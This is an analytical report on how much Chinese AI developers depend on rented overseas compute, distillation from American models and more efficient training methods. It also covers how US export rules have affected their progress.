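The total also excludes the later reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek used 512 H800s for about 198 hours to train a first version, R1-Zero, and for about 80 hours to train R1 itself. Creating training examples took another 5,000 chip-hours. Together these come to about 147,000 chip-hours, or 5% of V3's total, not counting the A100s on which DeepSeek first tried the method with a smaller model. MiniMax reported using about 258,000 H800-hours for reinforcement learning on its M1 model, according to *Buy versus Build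 an LLM* (2026).

The V3 figure is plausible. By the rule used earlier for LongCat-2.0, pretraining took

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

DeepSeek's H800s had to average about 35% of their peak 16-bit speed to finish pretraining V3 in 2.664 million GPU-hours. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that H800s usually reach 15% to 35% in pretraining, so DeepSeek's efficiency was high but plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies general scaling formulas to V3 and predicts about 2.5 million GPU-hours. Both checks rely on DeepSeek's own figure for the amount of training text.

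The number seemed startling because other developers had used far more computing time. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 30.84 million H100-hours, 11 times as many hours as V3, and performed no better, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). Some developers outside China have also reached small totals for the final run. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss took 2.1 million H100-hours, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM*.

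### Estimates for later models

The same rule gives estimates for newer models. The last column of the table shows how long pretraining would take on 36,000 B200s, the size of the cluster ByteDance planned in Malaysia, if the chips worked as efficiently as DeepSeek's H800s. Each B200 counts as 2.5 H100e, the ratio ChinaTalk uses.

| Model | Released | Parameters used per token | Tokens | Operations | Time on 36,000 B200s |
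|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 30 hours |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 27 hours |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | April 2026 | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 days |
| LongCat-2.0 | June 2026 | 48 billion | 35 trillion | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.8 days |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 104 billion | 35 trillion (assumed) | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | 8.2 days |
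| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 days |

The inputs for K2 and the newer DeepSeek models come from their technical reports, *Kimi K2* (2025), *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). V4.1-Flash uses 8 billion parameters per token when it reads a prompt and 16 billion when it writes a response. The table assumes that training uses all 16 billion.

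The estimate for K3 is the least certain because its model card gives the 104 billion parameters, but Moonshot has not disclosed how much text it used. *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) assumes 35 trillion tokens, the same as LongCat, and estimates 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, slightly more than the simple rule gives. If Moonshot used 45 trillion tokens, K3 would have needed about 23 million H800-hours, still fewer than Meta used for Llama 3.1-405B in 2024.

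Cunningham also points to Meituan's statement that the chips behind LongCat-2.0 had less memory than an H800, which has 80 gigabytes. That rules out the common guess, Huawei's Ascend 910C, which has 128 gigabytes, and suggests the older 910B or a similar chip. A 910B has one logic die instead of the 910C's two, so 50,000 of them would count as about 19,000 H100e rather than 38,000. The chips did the work of at most 10,000 H100s, so Meituan lost less computing power to inefficiency than the 910C guess implied.

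All these estimates leave out post-training, which is growing. For V3, post-training took 0.2% as many hours as pretraining, but for a model released a year later, DeepSeek spent more than 10% of the pretraining cost on it, according to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). For K3, Moonshot trained nine teacher models and combined them into one, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. If that took as much compute as pretraining, K3 would have needed the Malaysian cluster for about 16 days instead of eight.

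### How far one rented cluster goes

At 2.5 H100e each, 36,000 B200s amount to 90,000 H100e. At full use, they could supply the 2.788 million GPU-hours used to train V3 in about 31 hours, or 34 hours if a B200 counts as 2.3 H100e. Nobody would train V3 this way, because chips spend more time exchanging results when so many work on one model of modest size. But a tenth of the cluster could train it in about 13 days.

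Much smaller rentals would also have been enough. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwells in Indonesia are together faster than the cluster DeepSeek used, and could do the equivalent of V3's GPU-hours in about 20 days. The deal was therefore large enough to train a model like V3 from scratch, despite the objection that it was far too small for a frontier model. That objection is more reasonable for K3, whose pretraining would take those chips more than four months.

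Moonshot reportedly trained K3 on 20,000 Hopper chips. Pretraining would take about 37 days on that many chips, so the report is at least arithmetically plausible. A single large cluster is enough for the final training run of a 2026 flagship model, and the planned Malaysian cluster is several times larger than necessary.

These numbers weaken both the argument that rentals are too small to matter and the argument that developers had to go abroad. The chips DeepSeek used to train V3 equal less than 2% of the 116,000 H800s that China bought legally. A developer with about a sixth of those H800s in one place could have pretrained K3 in five or six weeks.

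A whole research programme needs far more compute than the final training run, which Cunningham thinks may be a fifth of the total or less. If the share was between a tenth and a fifth for K3, the programme would take six weeks to three months on the Malaysian cluster, but six months to a year on 20,000 Hoppers. Moonshot released K3 a year after K2, so a developer with only those Hoppers would have had little compute to spare. Renting more could have sped up its work considerably, even if it trained the final model at home.

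### Where the savings come from

Chinese developers credit several methods for their small budgets. Of these, mixture-of-experts saves the most training compute. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. K3 has 896 experts in a layer and uses 16, plus two that process every token, so it uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters per token.

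Cunningham calculates that LongCat would have needed 33 times as much compute if it had used all its parameters for every token. That exaggerates the saving, because a conventional model could probably match LongCat at a much smaller size. Comparing V3 with Llama 3.1-405B is fairer because they performed about equally well. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, 11 times as many as the 37 billion V3 uses, and it also took 11 times as many training hours. This suggests that mixture-of-experts accounts for most of V3's efficiency advantage over Llama.

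The method does not save memory to the same extent, because the chips have to hold every expert, including the idle ones. They must also keep sending tokens to experts on other chips. DeepSeek arranged V3's training so that the chips exchanged data while they calculated, so the H800's slow links slowed training much less. In its launch post, Moonshot recommends running K3 on systems that link at least 64 chips.

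Attention, the part of a model that relates each token to earlier ones, relies on a stored record of the text so far, called the KV cache. Normally this cache contains separate entries for each of many parallel attention units. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention saves memory by storing one compressed entry that they all share. In K3, which uses the same technique, the entry takes up 1,152 bytes per token in each layer instead of 49,152, according to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*.

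Moonshot uses that technique in only about a quarter of K3's attention layers. The rest keep a summary that stays the same size as the text grows. In an earlier test model, this design cut memory use by up to 75% and produced output up to six times as fast with a million tokens of input, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. But below about 2,900 tokens, the fixed-size summaries take up more memory than they save.

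DeepSeek's model compares each new token with only a selection of earlier ones. With a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27% as many operations per token as V3.2 and 10% as much KV cache. Savings like these reduce the computation and memory needed to serve users and to generate the long attempts that reinforcement learning requires. The savings are smaller in pretraining, much of which uses shorter texts.

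Low-precision arithmetic saves time and memory. DeepSeek did much of V3's training with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. The 8-bit numbers take half the space and double an H800's peak speed, but the actual speedup was less than double. V3's average speed was about 17% of the 8-bit peak, and Denain and Wu consider the same speed possible with 16-bit numbers. Newer models store some parameters in 4 bits, but *DeepSeek-V4* reports that today's chips multiply these no faster than 8-bit ones, so they mainly save memory.

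### How fast the methods improve

Moonshot estimates that K3's design, training methods and data together made it about 2.5 times as efficient as K2, which came out a year earlier. That is close to the threefold yearly improvement assumed in the earlier illustration of how far losing chips would set a developer back. At Moonshot's rate, a developer that lost a third of its compute would fall behind by a little over five months, instead of almost four and a half.

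K3 also used far more compute than K2. If K3 trained on 35 trillion tokens, its pretraining took about seven times as many operations as K2's. That extra compute contributed 2.9 doublings, and better methods contributed 1.3. Even if Moonshot trained K3 on no more text than K2, extra compute contributed 1.7 doublings, still more than better methods. Moonshot therefore could not have reached K3's level through efficiency alone.

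DeepSeek's recent progress looks faster. The company reports that the pretrained version of V4.1-Flash performs about as well on knowledge, reasoning and coding as the pretrained version of V4-Pro, released five months earlier. The table's estimates suggest that V4.1-Flash took less than half as much compute to train. At that pace, training efficiency would improve about sevenfold in a year, but one developer's comparison of two of its own models is weak evidence for a yearly rate. DeepSeek attributes part of the gain to better training data.

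Two papers differ on how much efficiency gains depend on having a lot of compute. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* uses V3 to argue that better algorithms could keep improving models even if compute suddenly stopped growing, and that export controls therefore cannot halt progress completely. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) is more sceptical because some inventions, including the transformer design behind nearly all language models, save proportionally more compute in larger training runs. Developers with the most compute therefore gain the most from these inventions.

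Good methods can produce a strong model from a small training run, as V3 shows, but Moonshot still chose to scale up for K3 once it had better methods. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot argues in the K3 report that open developers have neglected pretraining and will fall further behind the best closed models unless they scale it up.

### Finding better methods takes compute

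The main objection to treating efficiency as a separate explanation is that researchers need chips to find efficient methods. Final training runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, according to Denain and Wu. They estimate 12.3% for Zhipu and 22.6% for MiniMax over roughly the following year. Most of the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models the companies never released.

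These figures are shares of spending. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so they account for a smaller share of the computation. MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on a guess about one video model, and it falls to about 12% when the company's video models are excluded.

Some experiments have to be large, because a method that works in a small model can fail in a big one. DeepSeek found that hyper-connections, a promising way of connecting a model's layers, often made training unstable in models with many layers, so it developed a more constrained version for V4. Two other fixes kept V4's training stable, but DeepSeek says it does not fully understand why they work. Moonshot tested K3's new attention method in a model with 48 billion parameters before using it in one almost 60 times as large.

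A developer can avoid some of this expense by copying what others have found. K3 uses DeepSeek's compressed attention and builds on its methods for distributing work among experts, so DeepSeek had already run many of the experiments behind K3. If followers could copy most of what they needed, they should spend a larger share of their research compute on final runs than OpenAI does. MiniMax fits that prediction, but Zhipu barely does. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the matter.

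American developers can also learn efficiency techniques from Chinese papers. Epoch AI notes that a technique that helps both sides equally leaves a tenfold difference in compute unchanged. Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI concludes that efficiency probably cannot make up for a difference that large, although it does not rule out the possibility.

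It is unclear how much of this experimental compute came from overseas rentals. MiniMax does all its research on cloud services, and Zhipu relies mainly on computing power from other companies, but those chips could be in China. Since remote clusters are poorly suited to experiments, chips rented overseas may help developers improve their methods mostly by handling large training runs, freeing domestic chips for experiments. In that case, a developer that lost its rentals would also find new methods more slowly.

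### What Chinese developers say about shortages

DeepSeek acknowledges in its papers that compute limits its models. *DeepSeek-V3.2* attributes the model's narrower world knowledge to less total training compute, and describes plans to use more in pretraining. It also criticises open developers for using too little compute in post-training, and warns that closed models appear to be pulling ahead. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu, has also suggested that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

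Before V3, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said that the company's problem had never been money but bans on advanced chips. In the leaked talk with investors, he reportedly said DeepSeek had been allocated roughly 16,000 Huawei chips, equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwells. Cunningham finds that ratio reasonable for inference but estimates that it takes eight to ten Huawei chips to match one Blackwell when training a frontier model. By that estimate, the allocation would equal 1,600 to 2,000 Blackwells for training, fewer than INF Tech accessed through its rental in Indonesia.

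A writer for the newsletter Understanding AI also heard about compute shortages on a ten-day trip to China that included a meeting with Moonshot's researchers in Beijing. The writer's article, *A big lesson of my China visit*, concludes that these shortages are holding Chinese AI back, and cites an estimate that OpenAI has about as much compute as the whole Chinese AI industry.

Some of the shortage affects serving users more than training. Moonshot, for example, paused new subscriptions after K3's release. *The Week the Race Happened* reports that DeepSeek tells customers that how far V4-Pro's price can fall depends on how fast Huawei can build its new systems. But a company short of chips for its customers also has fewer for research, so the two shortages are hard to separate.

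### Reasons to understate compute

Low reported compute figures make Chinese developers look more efficient and less in need of restricted chips, which is why ChinaTalk raised V3's training hours by half when estimating compute demand. A company that used smuggled chips would have an even stronger reason to leave them out of its figures.

Developers have limited room to understate the compute used in the final run, however, because anyone can download the models and count their parameters. They would have to hide the extra compute in the amount of training text or in post-training. Moderate understatement also wouldn't change the comparison with rented clusters. If DeepSeek used 50% more compute than it reported, training V3 on the Malaysian cluster would have taken 46 hours instead of 31. Even with ten times the reported compute, it would have taken only 13 days.

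Developers may also have reasons to exaggerate a shortage. A company raising money for chips benefits from stressing how badly it needs them, and blaming a model's weaknesses on a lack of compute is more flattering than blaming the company's researchers. Liang's leaked remarks are more credible than a public complaint would be, because he expected them to stay private and the leak reportedly led DeepSeek to pause its fundraising.

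The larger distortion in the headline figures is that they omit research compute. Zhipu and MiniMax had to disclose their research spending when they listed in Hong Kong. Over a year, Zhipu spent $216 million on research compute and MiniMax $141 million, about 39 and 25 times the widely quoted cost of DeepSeek's V3. At $2 per GPU-hour, Zhipu's spending would have paid for about 12,000 H800s running all year, six times as many as DeepSeek used for V3's final run. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024.

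## Breaking down the gap: compute, distillation and method

The Institute for Progress estimates that the leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, and that this alone should put them about 13 months ahead. Their measured lead is roughly half that. Either compute matters less than the institute thinks, or something else is helping Chinese developers keep up. The usual explanations for such help are distillation and better methods.

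### From 16 times the compute to 13 months

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* explains where the two figures come from. The institute compared the compute available to the top American developers with that available to Chinese developers, "even counting" what the Chinese rent abroad. It then used the past relationship between compute and capability to convert the ratio into time. The 13-month lead expected from the US compute advantage therefore already accounts for China's rented chips, and it would be longer without them.

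The 16-fold ratio is more plausible as a comparison between leading developers, as ChinaTalk describes it, than between the two countries, as 80,000 Hours presents it. The institute itself estimated in October that China had access to 4.6 million H100e. Sixteen times that is about 74 million, more than three times what the leading chip companies had sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

Other published ratios measure different things. 80,000 Hours also reports that the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, but this excludes the chips that China imports, smuggles or rents. In August, another Institute for Progress publication, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), put the American advantage at about ten times and the lead at about eight months. For the tenfold figure, it cited work by the same team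 that had not yet been published.

A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so a lead of 13 months makes each doubling worth about 3.25 months. This assumes the frontier advances as fast as if compute grew 13-fold a year and methods stayed the same, though in reality both improve. Moonshot's progress provides a rough check. In the year between Kimi K2 and K3, its efficiency grew 2.5-fold and its pretraining compute about sevenfold, if K3 trained on 35 trillion tokens. Together these make 4.2 doublings, or one every 2.9 months, close to the institute's rate.

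The measured gap may be the less reliable of the two figures. American developers hold finished models back longer than Chinese developers do, so ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead. The real gap would then be about nine months, leaving only four of the 13 months to explain.

### What distillation is worth

The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation lets Chinese developers recover about 6.5 months, half the lead that compute should produce. 80,000 Hours compares this to giving them four times as many chips. The fourfold figure follows from the same estimate (6.5 months is two doublings at 3.25 months each), so it is not separate evidence.

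According to ChinaTalk, the institute based its estimate partly on DeepSeek's experiments with R1. DeepSeek used R1's answers to train smaller models, including several from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. One small model trained on 800,000 such examples improved from 14.6% to 45.8% on a popular mathematics test, according to Hindustan Times. The table uses Epoch AI's figures to compare R1 with four of these smaller models on two mathematics tests, AIME and MATH, and on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions.

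| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The student models kept most of R1's skill on the MATH problems, even at a small fraction of its size, but lost much more on the GPQA science questions. Epoch AI therefore estimates that distillation cut the pretraining compute needed for a given GPQA score by several times, but for a given MATH score by a factor of a hundred or more. Someone who looked only at MATH would greatly overestimate how much distillation helps a general model.

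The experiments also differ from what Chinese developers do with American models. DeepSeek was copying its own model and could use all of R1's written reasoning. OpenAI and Anthropic now hide their models' full reasoning, although Chinese companies had access to some of it for a time. The models trained on R1's output were also small ones catching up with a larger model, whereas K3 is a huge model meant to compete with the most advanced ones.

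Epoch AI looked for broader evidence and found two examples. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only part of its training process, so it accounts for at most a sixfold reduction in training tokens. The second example is OpenAI's "mini" models, which were distilled from larger ones and probably have several times fewer parameters. In direct comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, though the small models do considerably worse on some benchmarks, especially those that test knowledge. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can shrink a tenfold compute gap by a factor of several, but cannot close it.

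A fourfold gain fits that conclusion, but both estimates rely on the R1 experiments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Two other published estimates are also linked, through Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington. He told Hindustan Times that the gap, which the article put at three to six months, could almost double without distillation. The August report, which he co-wrote, stated that countering distillation could add about seven months to the American lead. That figure came from "a US industry estimate", and the American AI industry has an interest in a high one. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* gives a somewhat lower estimate, in which a gap of three to six months grows to about nine if distillation becomes harder.

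These estimates range from about three to seven months. The lower end seems more likely if American developers do hold their models back for two months, because less of the expected lead is then missing.

### How much Chinese developers collect

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on the scale of distillation. In February 2026 it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting about 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, of which MiniMax accounted for about 13 million. In September it reported that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages in five months, and that Alibaba had collected 151 million of them over three months.

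Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens of text from its exchanges, or about 7,700 tokens from each. At the same rate, 180 million messages would contain about 1.4 trillion tokens. That is about 4% of the 35 trillion or so tokens in a large pretraining run, but about 350 times the 4 billion or so that DeepSeek's student models needed from R1 for distillation. The conversion is rough because the messages counted in September may be shorter than MiniMax's exchanges.

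The amount of data a developer collects is a poor measure of how much it benefits. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes most distillation as rather benign. Developers often use a strong model to clean up and refine data they already have, which uses many tokens but yields few worth training on. The article describes the likely effect of the campaigns in the February report as very mixed, and DeepSeek's use as quite small. Alibaba collected by far the most in the September figures, yet the Chinese models that attracted the most attention in the summer came from Moonshot and Zhipu. Alibaba may have collected its data too late to affect the models it had released by then.

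Anthropic has a commercial reason to stress distillation, because cheap Chinese models compete with its own. Alberto argues in *White House’s Response to China Lacks Confidence in America* that the company has every incentive to portray Chinese AI as derivative. But Anthropic has taken steps against distillation that may cost it 5% to 7% of its revenue, according to Hindustan Times. It would have little reason to give up that much money if it wanted only a good argument for Washington. Anthropic says the measures have cut the amount of data collected by 90% to 99%, but it doubts that the effect will last.

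Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, sources that do not depend on American developers, and found that distillation had spread from research into ordinary industrial use. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* describes a project in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual training examples for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese. Meituan, the company behind LongCat-2.0, worked with Shanghai Jiao Tong on a project that used GPT-4o to write plans for coordinating AI agents and then trained a smaller model on those plans.

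The documents show that distillation is common. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that it appeals to developers who are short of chips because an American model has to answer a hard question only once, and the Chinese team can then reuse the answer. But the projects Reuters described mostly produced small or specialised models, and Chinese policy encourages distillation mainly as a way to bring cheap AI into factories. The documents are therefore much weaker evidence about how developers built K3 or GLM-5.2.

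People with inside knowledge also disagree about how much distillation matters. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

### The case for better methods

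Kimi K3 is the most disputed example. Kratsios accused Moonshot of developing it by distilling Anthropic's Fable model, but published no evidence. The People's Daily editorial credited Moonshot's own architecture and training methods.

A model trained on a stronger model's answers can surpass it, because the developer can improve on those answers through reinforcement learning and can use more than one teacher. K3's wins over Fable on several benchmarks are therefore a weak reason to dismiss the accusation, as some people did. The release dates are a better reason to doubt that K3 owes much to Fable in particular. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June and Moonshot released K3 in mid-July, so unless Moonshot had earlier access, Fable's answers could have influenced only the last weeks of training, too late for most of pretraining. Moonshot could have learned from older Claude models for much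 longer.

Moonshot reports a 2.5-fold efficiency gain, equivalent to about four months of progress at 3.25 months per doubling. That gain includes better data, so Moonshot's figures do not separate architecture from distillation. If some of the data came from American models, part of the gain is due to distillation, and architecture accounts for less than the full 2.5-fold.

Several researchers nonetheless think distillation gets too much credit. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that answers from frontier models give a new model an excellent start in learning to reason, but argues that they are not the main driver of Chinese progress and that losing them would not slow it much. Chan, the Brookings researcher, argued in testimony to a House committee that distillation can improve a model only so much, and pointed to original work published by Chinese developers. Epoch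 AI agrees that distillation cannot replace large-scale reinforcement learning.

If distillation contributes little, something else must account for the missing months. Better Chinese methods could do so only if they gave Chinese developers an advantage over American ones, which Epoch AI doubts. The other possibility is that compute is worth less than the institute assumes. If a 16-fold advantage produced only the measured 6.5 months and nothing else helped China, each doubling would be worth about 1.6 months. Losing rented chips would then matter half as much as it does under the institute's assumption.

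ChinaTalk suggests a broader explanation that it calls "drafting", after the way a cyclist saves energy by riding close behind another. Drafting includes distillation and copying ideas that others have already tested. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers produced their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, against a very speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. DeepSeek's good engineering and its position as a follower probably each explain part of that difference.

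Followers can also save money by buying the same training materials later. American developers pay high prices for new datasets and for the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning, which sellers often offer more widely some months later. In ChinaTalk's example, a developer that waits a few months and pays a tenth of the price can spend the savings elsewhere. ChinaTalk therefore thinks China gains somewhat more than 6.5 months from following the United States. Blocking distillation would remove only part of that benefit.

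### The gap without rented chips

The institute's figures allow an estimate of how much further behind China would be without its rentals. The calculation below is illustrative and depends on the figure of 3.25 months per doubling.

In ChinaTalk's April count, rented chips made up 36% of China's compute. Removing them would leave 64%, so the total would shrink by a factor of 1 / 0.64, or about 1.56. The American advantage would grow from 16-fold to 25-fold. A factor of 1.56 is 0.64 doublings, and

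0.64 × 3.25 ≈ 2.1 months.

The April count is uncertain, and the rented share could be from about 25% to 50%. Without that computing power, Chinese models would be further behind by about 1.3 months to a little over three. The share is about a fifth in the newer counts, which would add one month to the gap, and 22% by the institute's figure, which would add 1.2 months. A gap of six or seven months would therefore become one of seven to ten.

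These delays are shorter than those in the first section's illustration because that calculation counted only methods improving threefold a year, while the 3.25-month value also includes the growth of compute. The 3.25-month value therefore suits a developer that loses its rented chips once and then adds new chips as fast as before.

| Share of compute lost | Delay if compute keeps growing | Delay if only methods improve |
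|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.0 months | 2.4 months |
| 25% | 1.3 months | 3.1 months |
| 36% | 2.1 months | 4.9 months |
| 50% | 3.3 months | 7.6 months |
| 80% | 7.5 months | 17.6 months |

The right-hand column may be more realistic for a company whose growth depended on renting. The Institute for Progress expected rented compute to almost triple by 2027, so a ban on renting would cut off access to future chips as well as present ones. The length of the delay would then depend on how quickly Chinese factories and other suppliers could replace them.

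Estimates of how fast methods improve also vary widely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds that the training compute needed for a given level of ability falls severalfold each year, and perhaps tenfold or more. At tenfold, better methods alone match a doubling of compute in 3.6 months. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates 16-fold to 60-fold by comparing the models that reached each level of ability with the least training compute, which would shorten that time to two to three months. One commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* considers the estimate too high for this purpose, but also thinks that threefold is too low. The fastest estimates may include some of the benefit of distillation, since a small model that learned from a large one looks very efficient if the estimate leaves out the compute used to train the large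 model.

The value of a doubling may also change as the compute gap widens. Fist and colleagues think stricter controls could increase the American advantage from ten times to well over 100 times, adding "several months" to the lead. Their best case, with distillation blocked as well, is a lead of more than two years. The current eight-month lead plus seven months from blocking distillation makes 15, so the extra compute would have to add at least nine more. For a tenfold increase, that is about 2.7 months per doubling. But if today's tenfold advantage would produce a 15-month lead without distillation, as their figures imply, each doubling is worth 4.5 months. Using these two values, losing 36% of its compute would set China back by 1.7 to 2.9 months.

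The calculation also treats every H100e as equally useful, although rented chips are probably better for training than most of the chips held in China. When Meituan trained LongCat-2.0, its Chinese chips seem to have done about half as much work as their H100e count implies. If all domestic chips counted for half, the rented share in the April count would rise from 36% to 43%, and losing it would cause a delay of 2.6 months. Counting only large clusters of advanced chips, as ChinaTalk did in November, raises the share from a fifth to a third and the delay from 1 month to 1.9 months.

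Some rented chips matter less for model development because they serve customers abroad. Losing them would hurt a company's sales and slow its service, but it would delay the next model only if the company replaced them with chips it uses for training.

### Why some companies would lose much more

Some companies depend on rented compute more than others, which a national average hides. DeepSeek has reportedly trained its models in China, while Alibaba and ByteDance have reportedly trained theirs in Southeast Asia. If a company rents 80% of the compute it uses for research and training, losing all of that rented compute would set it back about seven and a half months, even if its remaining compute kept growing at the usual pace. If it rents 90%, the delay would be almost 11 months.

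The national gap would grow by less than that, because it depends only on the best Chinese model. If Alibaba and ByteDance fell behind, a developer that rents less could take the lead. Meituan judged its LongCat-2.0, which was trained entirely on Chinese chips, to be about four months behind the best American models when it came out. So even if a ban on renting crippled the companies most exposed to it, it could set China as a whole back by only a few months.

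It would still affect the others, because Chinese developers build on one another's published methods. If some can run fewer large experiments, the rest will have less to copy.

### Why the contributions do not add up

Rented chips, distillation and better methods each multiply the effect of the others, so if each is credited with a share of China's progress, the shares can add up to more than 100%.

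If the chips held in China provide 1 unit of compute, renting raises the total to 1.56 units. If distillation makes every unit four times as productive, the total becomes equivalent to 6.25 units. Removing distillation would reduce that total by 75%, and removing rentals would reduce it by 36%. These percentages can add up to 111% because each measures the effect of removing one factor while keeping the other.

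Measuring in months solves this problem in the simplest case. Losing distillation would set Chinese developers back 6.5 months and losing the rentals 2.1 months, so losing both would set them back 8.6 months. But the two figures can be added only if distillation is equally useful with any number of chips, which is unlikely. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* cites Anthropic's finding that large-scale distillation still takes substantial compute. A developer has to train its model on the answers it collects and then needs more compute for reinforcement learning.

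Suppose that without rented chips, distillation tripled the value of China's compute instead of quadrupling it. Losing the rentals would then reduce the total from 6.25 to 3 and set China back 3.4 months. Losing distillation alone would still set it back 6.5 months, and losing both, 8.6 months. The separate losses now add up to 9.9 months because 1.3 months depend on having both and are counted twice, and there is no correct way to assign them to one cause or the other.

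Distillation and rented chips can also replace each other. A former ByteDance researcher quoted in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* said that shortages of chips and good data had led some Chinese developers to distil Claude "just to be fast". A developer that lost its rented chips might distil more. If this raised the benefit of distillation from fourfold to fivefold, losing the rentals would set the developer back only about one month. American efforts to block distillation would make it harder to compensate in this way, so restrictions on chip rental and on distillation would each have a greater effect if the other were in force.

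American policy proposals often combine restrictions on compute with restrictions on distillation. Anthropic argues that a lack of compute holds back Chinese developers and that distillation and gaps in the export controls have kept them close. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* goes further and predicts that cutting China off from American chips, models and chipmaking tools would produce a lead of years. The lead in the illustration is smaller, at 13 months without distillation. Rented, imported and smuggled chips made up 68% of China's compute in the April count, and losing all of them would add a little over five months. The lead would reach two years only if China lost about nine-tenths of its compute. Controls on chipmaking tools could slowly bring China closer to that point by limiting domestic production.

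ByteDance probably rents more computing power abroad than any other Chinese company, but in July its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff that it would not distil other developers' models. According to the Chinese outlet LatePost, he argued that copying Claude could help ByteDance keep closing the gap but would make it hard to overtake the leaders. The Information reported a different motive, avoiding trouble with the White House. Zhang acknowledged that the decision was causing ByteDance to fall behind, according to Hindustan Times. If he is right, even a large supply of rented chips does not make up for losing distillation, at least in the short term.

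## What happened when access to chips changed

If Chinese developers depend heavily on rented chips, they should fall behind when they lose access to those chips. American rules on what these developers can buy or rent have changed several times since early 2025, and each change is a rough natural experiment. Only the November 2026 rule was aimed mainly at renting, and most of its effects have yet to appear.

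### The H20 ban of 2025

The Trump administration banned sales of Nvidia's H20 to China in April 2025. In November, the Financial Times reported that training in overseas data centres had increased steadily since the ban. Chinese developers kept releasing better models throughout this period.

This suggests that companies looked for computing power abroad when they lost a supply of chips at home. It is much weaker evidence that the overseas chips kept the models improving, because the H20 ban may have done little harm to training. The H20 was of little use for pretraining, and the administration reversed the ban within months.

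Some of the growth abroad would probably have happened even if the H20 had stayed on sale. DayOne's Nusajaya campus in Johor grew about eightfold during 2025, and a site of that size takes a long time to plan and build. Overseas data centres were also installing Blackwell chips, which Chinese companies would have wanted anyway and which Nvidia could not sell in China.

The United States changed other rules within weeks of the H20 ban. On 13 May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, two days before companies had to comply, according to WilmerHale's *US Export Controls On "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025). This removed a planned limit on chip supplies to the countries where Chinese companies rent computing power. At the same time, BIS warned that supplying chips to a cloud provider that trains models for Chinese companies was a "red flag" for possible military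 use, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. Because the first change made renting easier and the second made it riskier, nobody can isolate the effect of the H20 ban.

The ban's apparent effect also depends on which dates are compared. R1 briefly matched the best American system in February 2025, Chinese models were about eight and a half months behind at the end of that year, and most estimates for 2026 put them four to seven months behind. Comparing the first two figures could support a claim that the ban hurt, and comparing the last two could support a claim that it did nothing. The figures also come from different measures.

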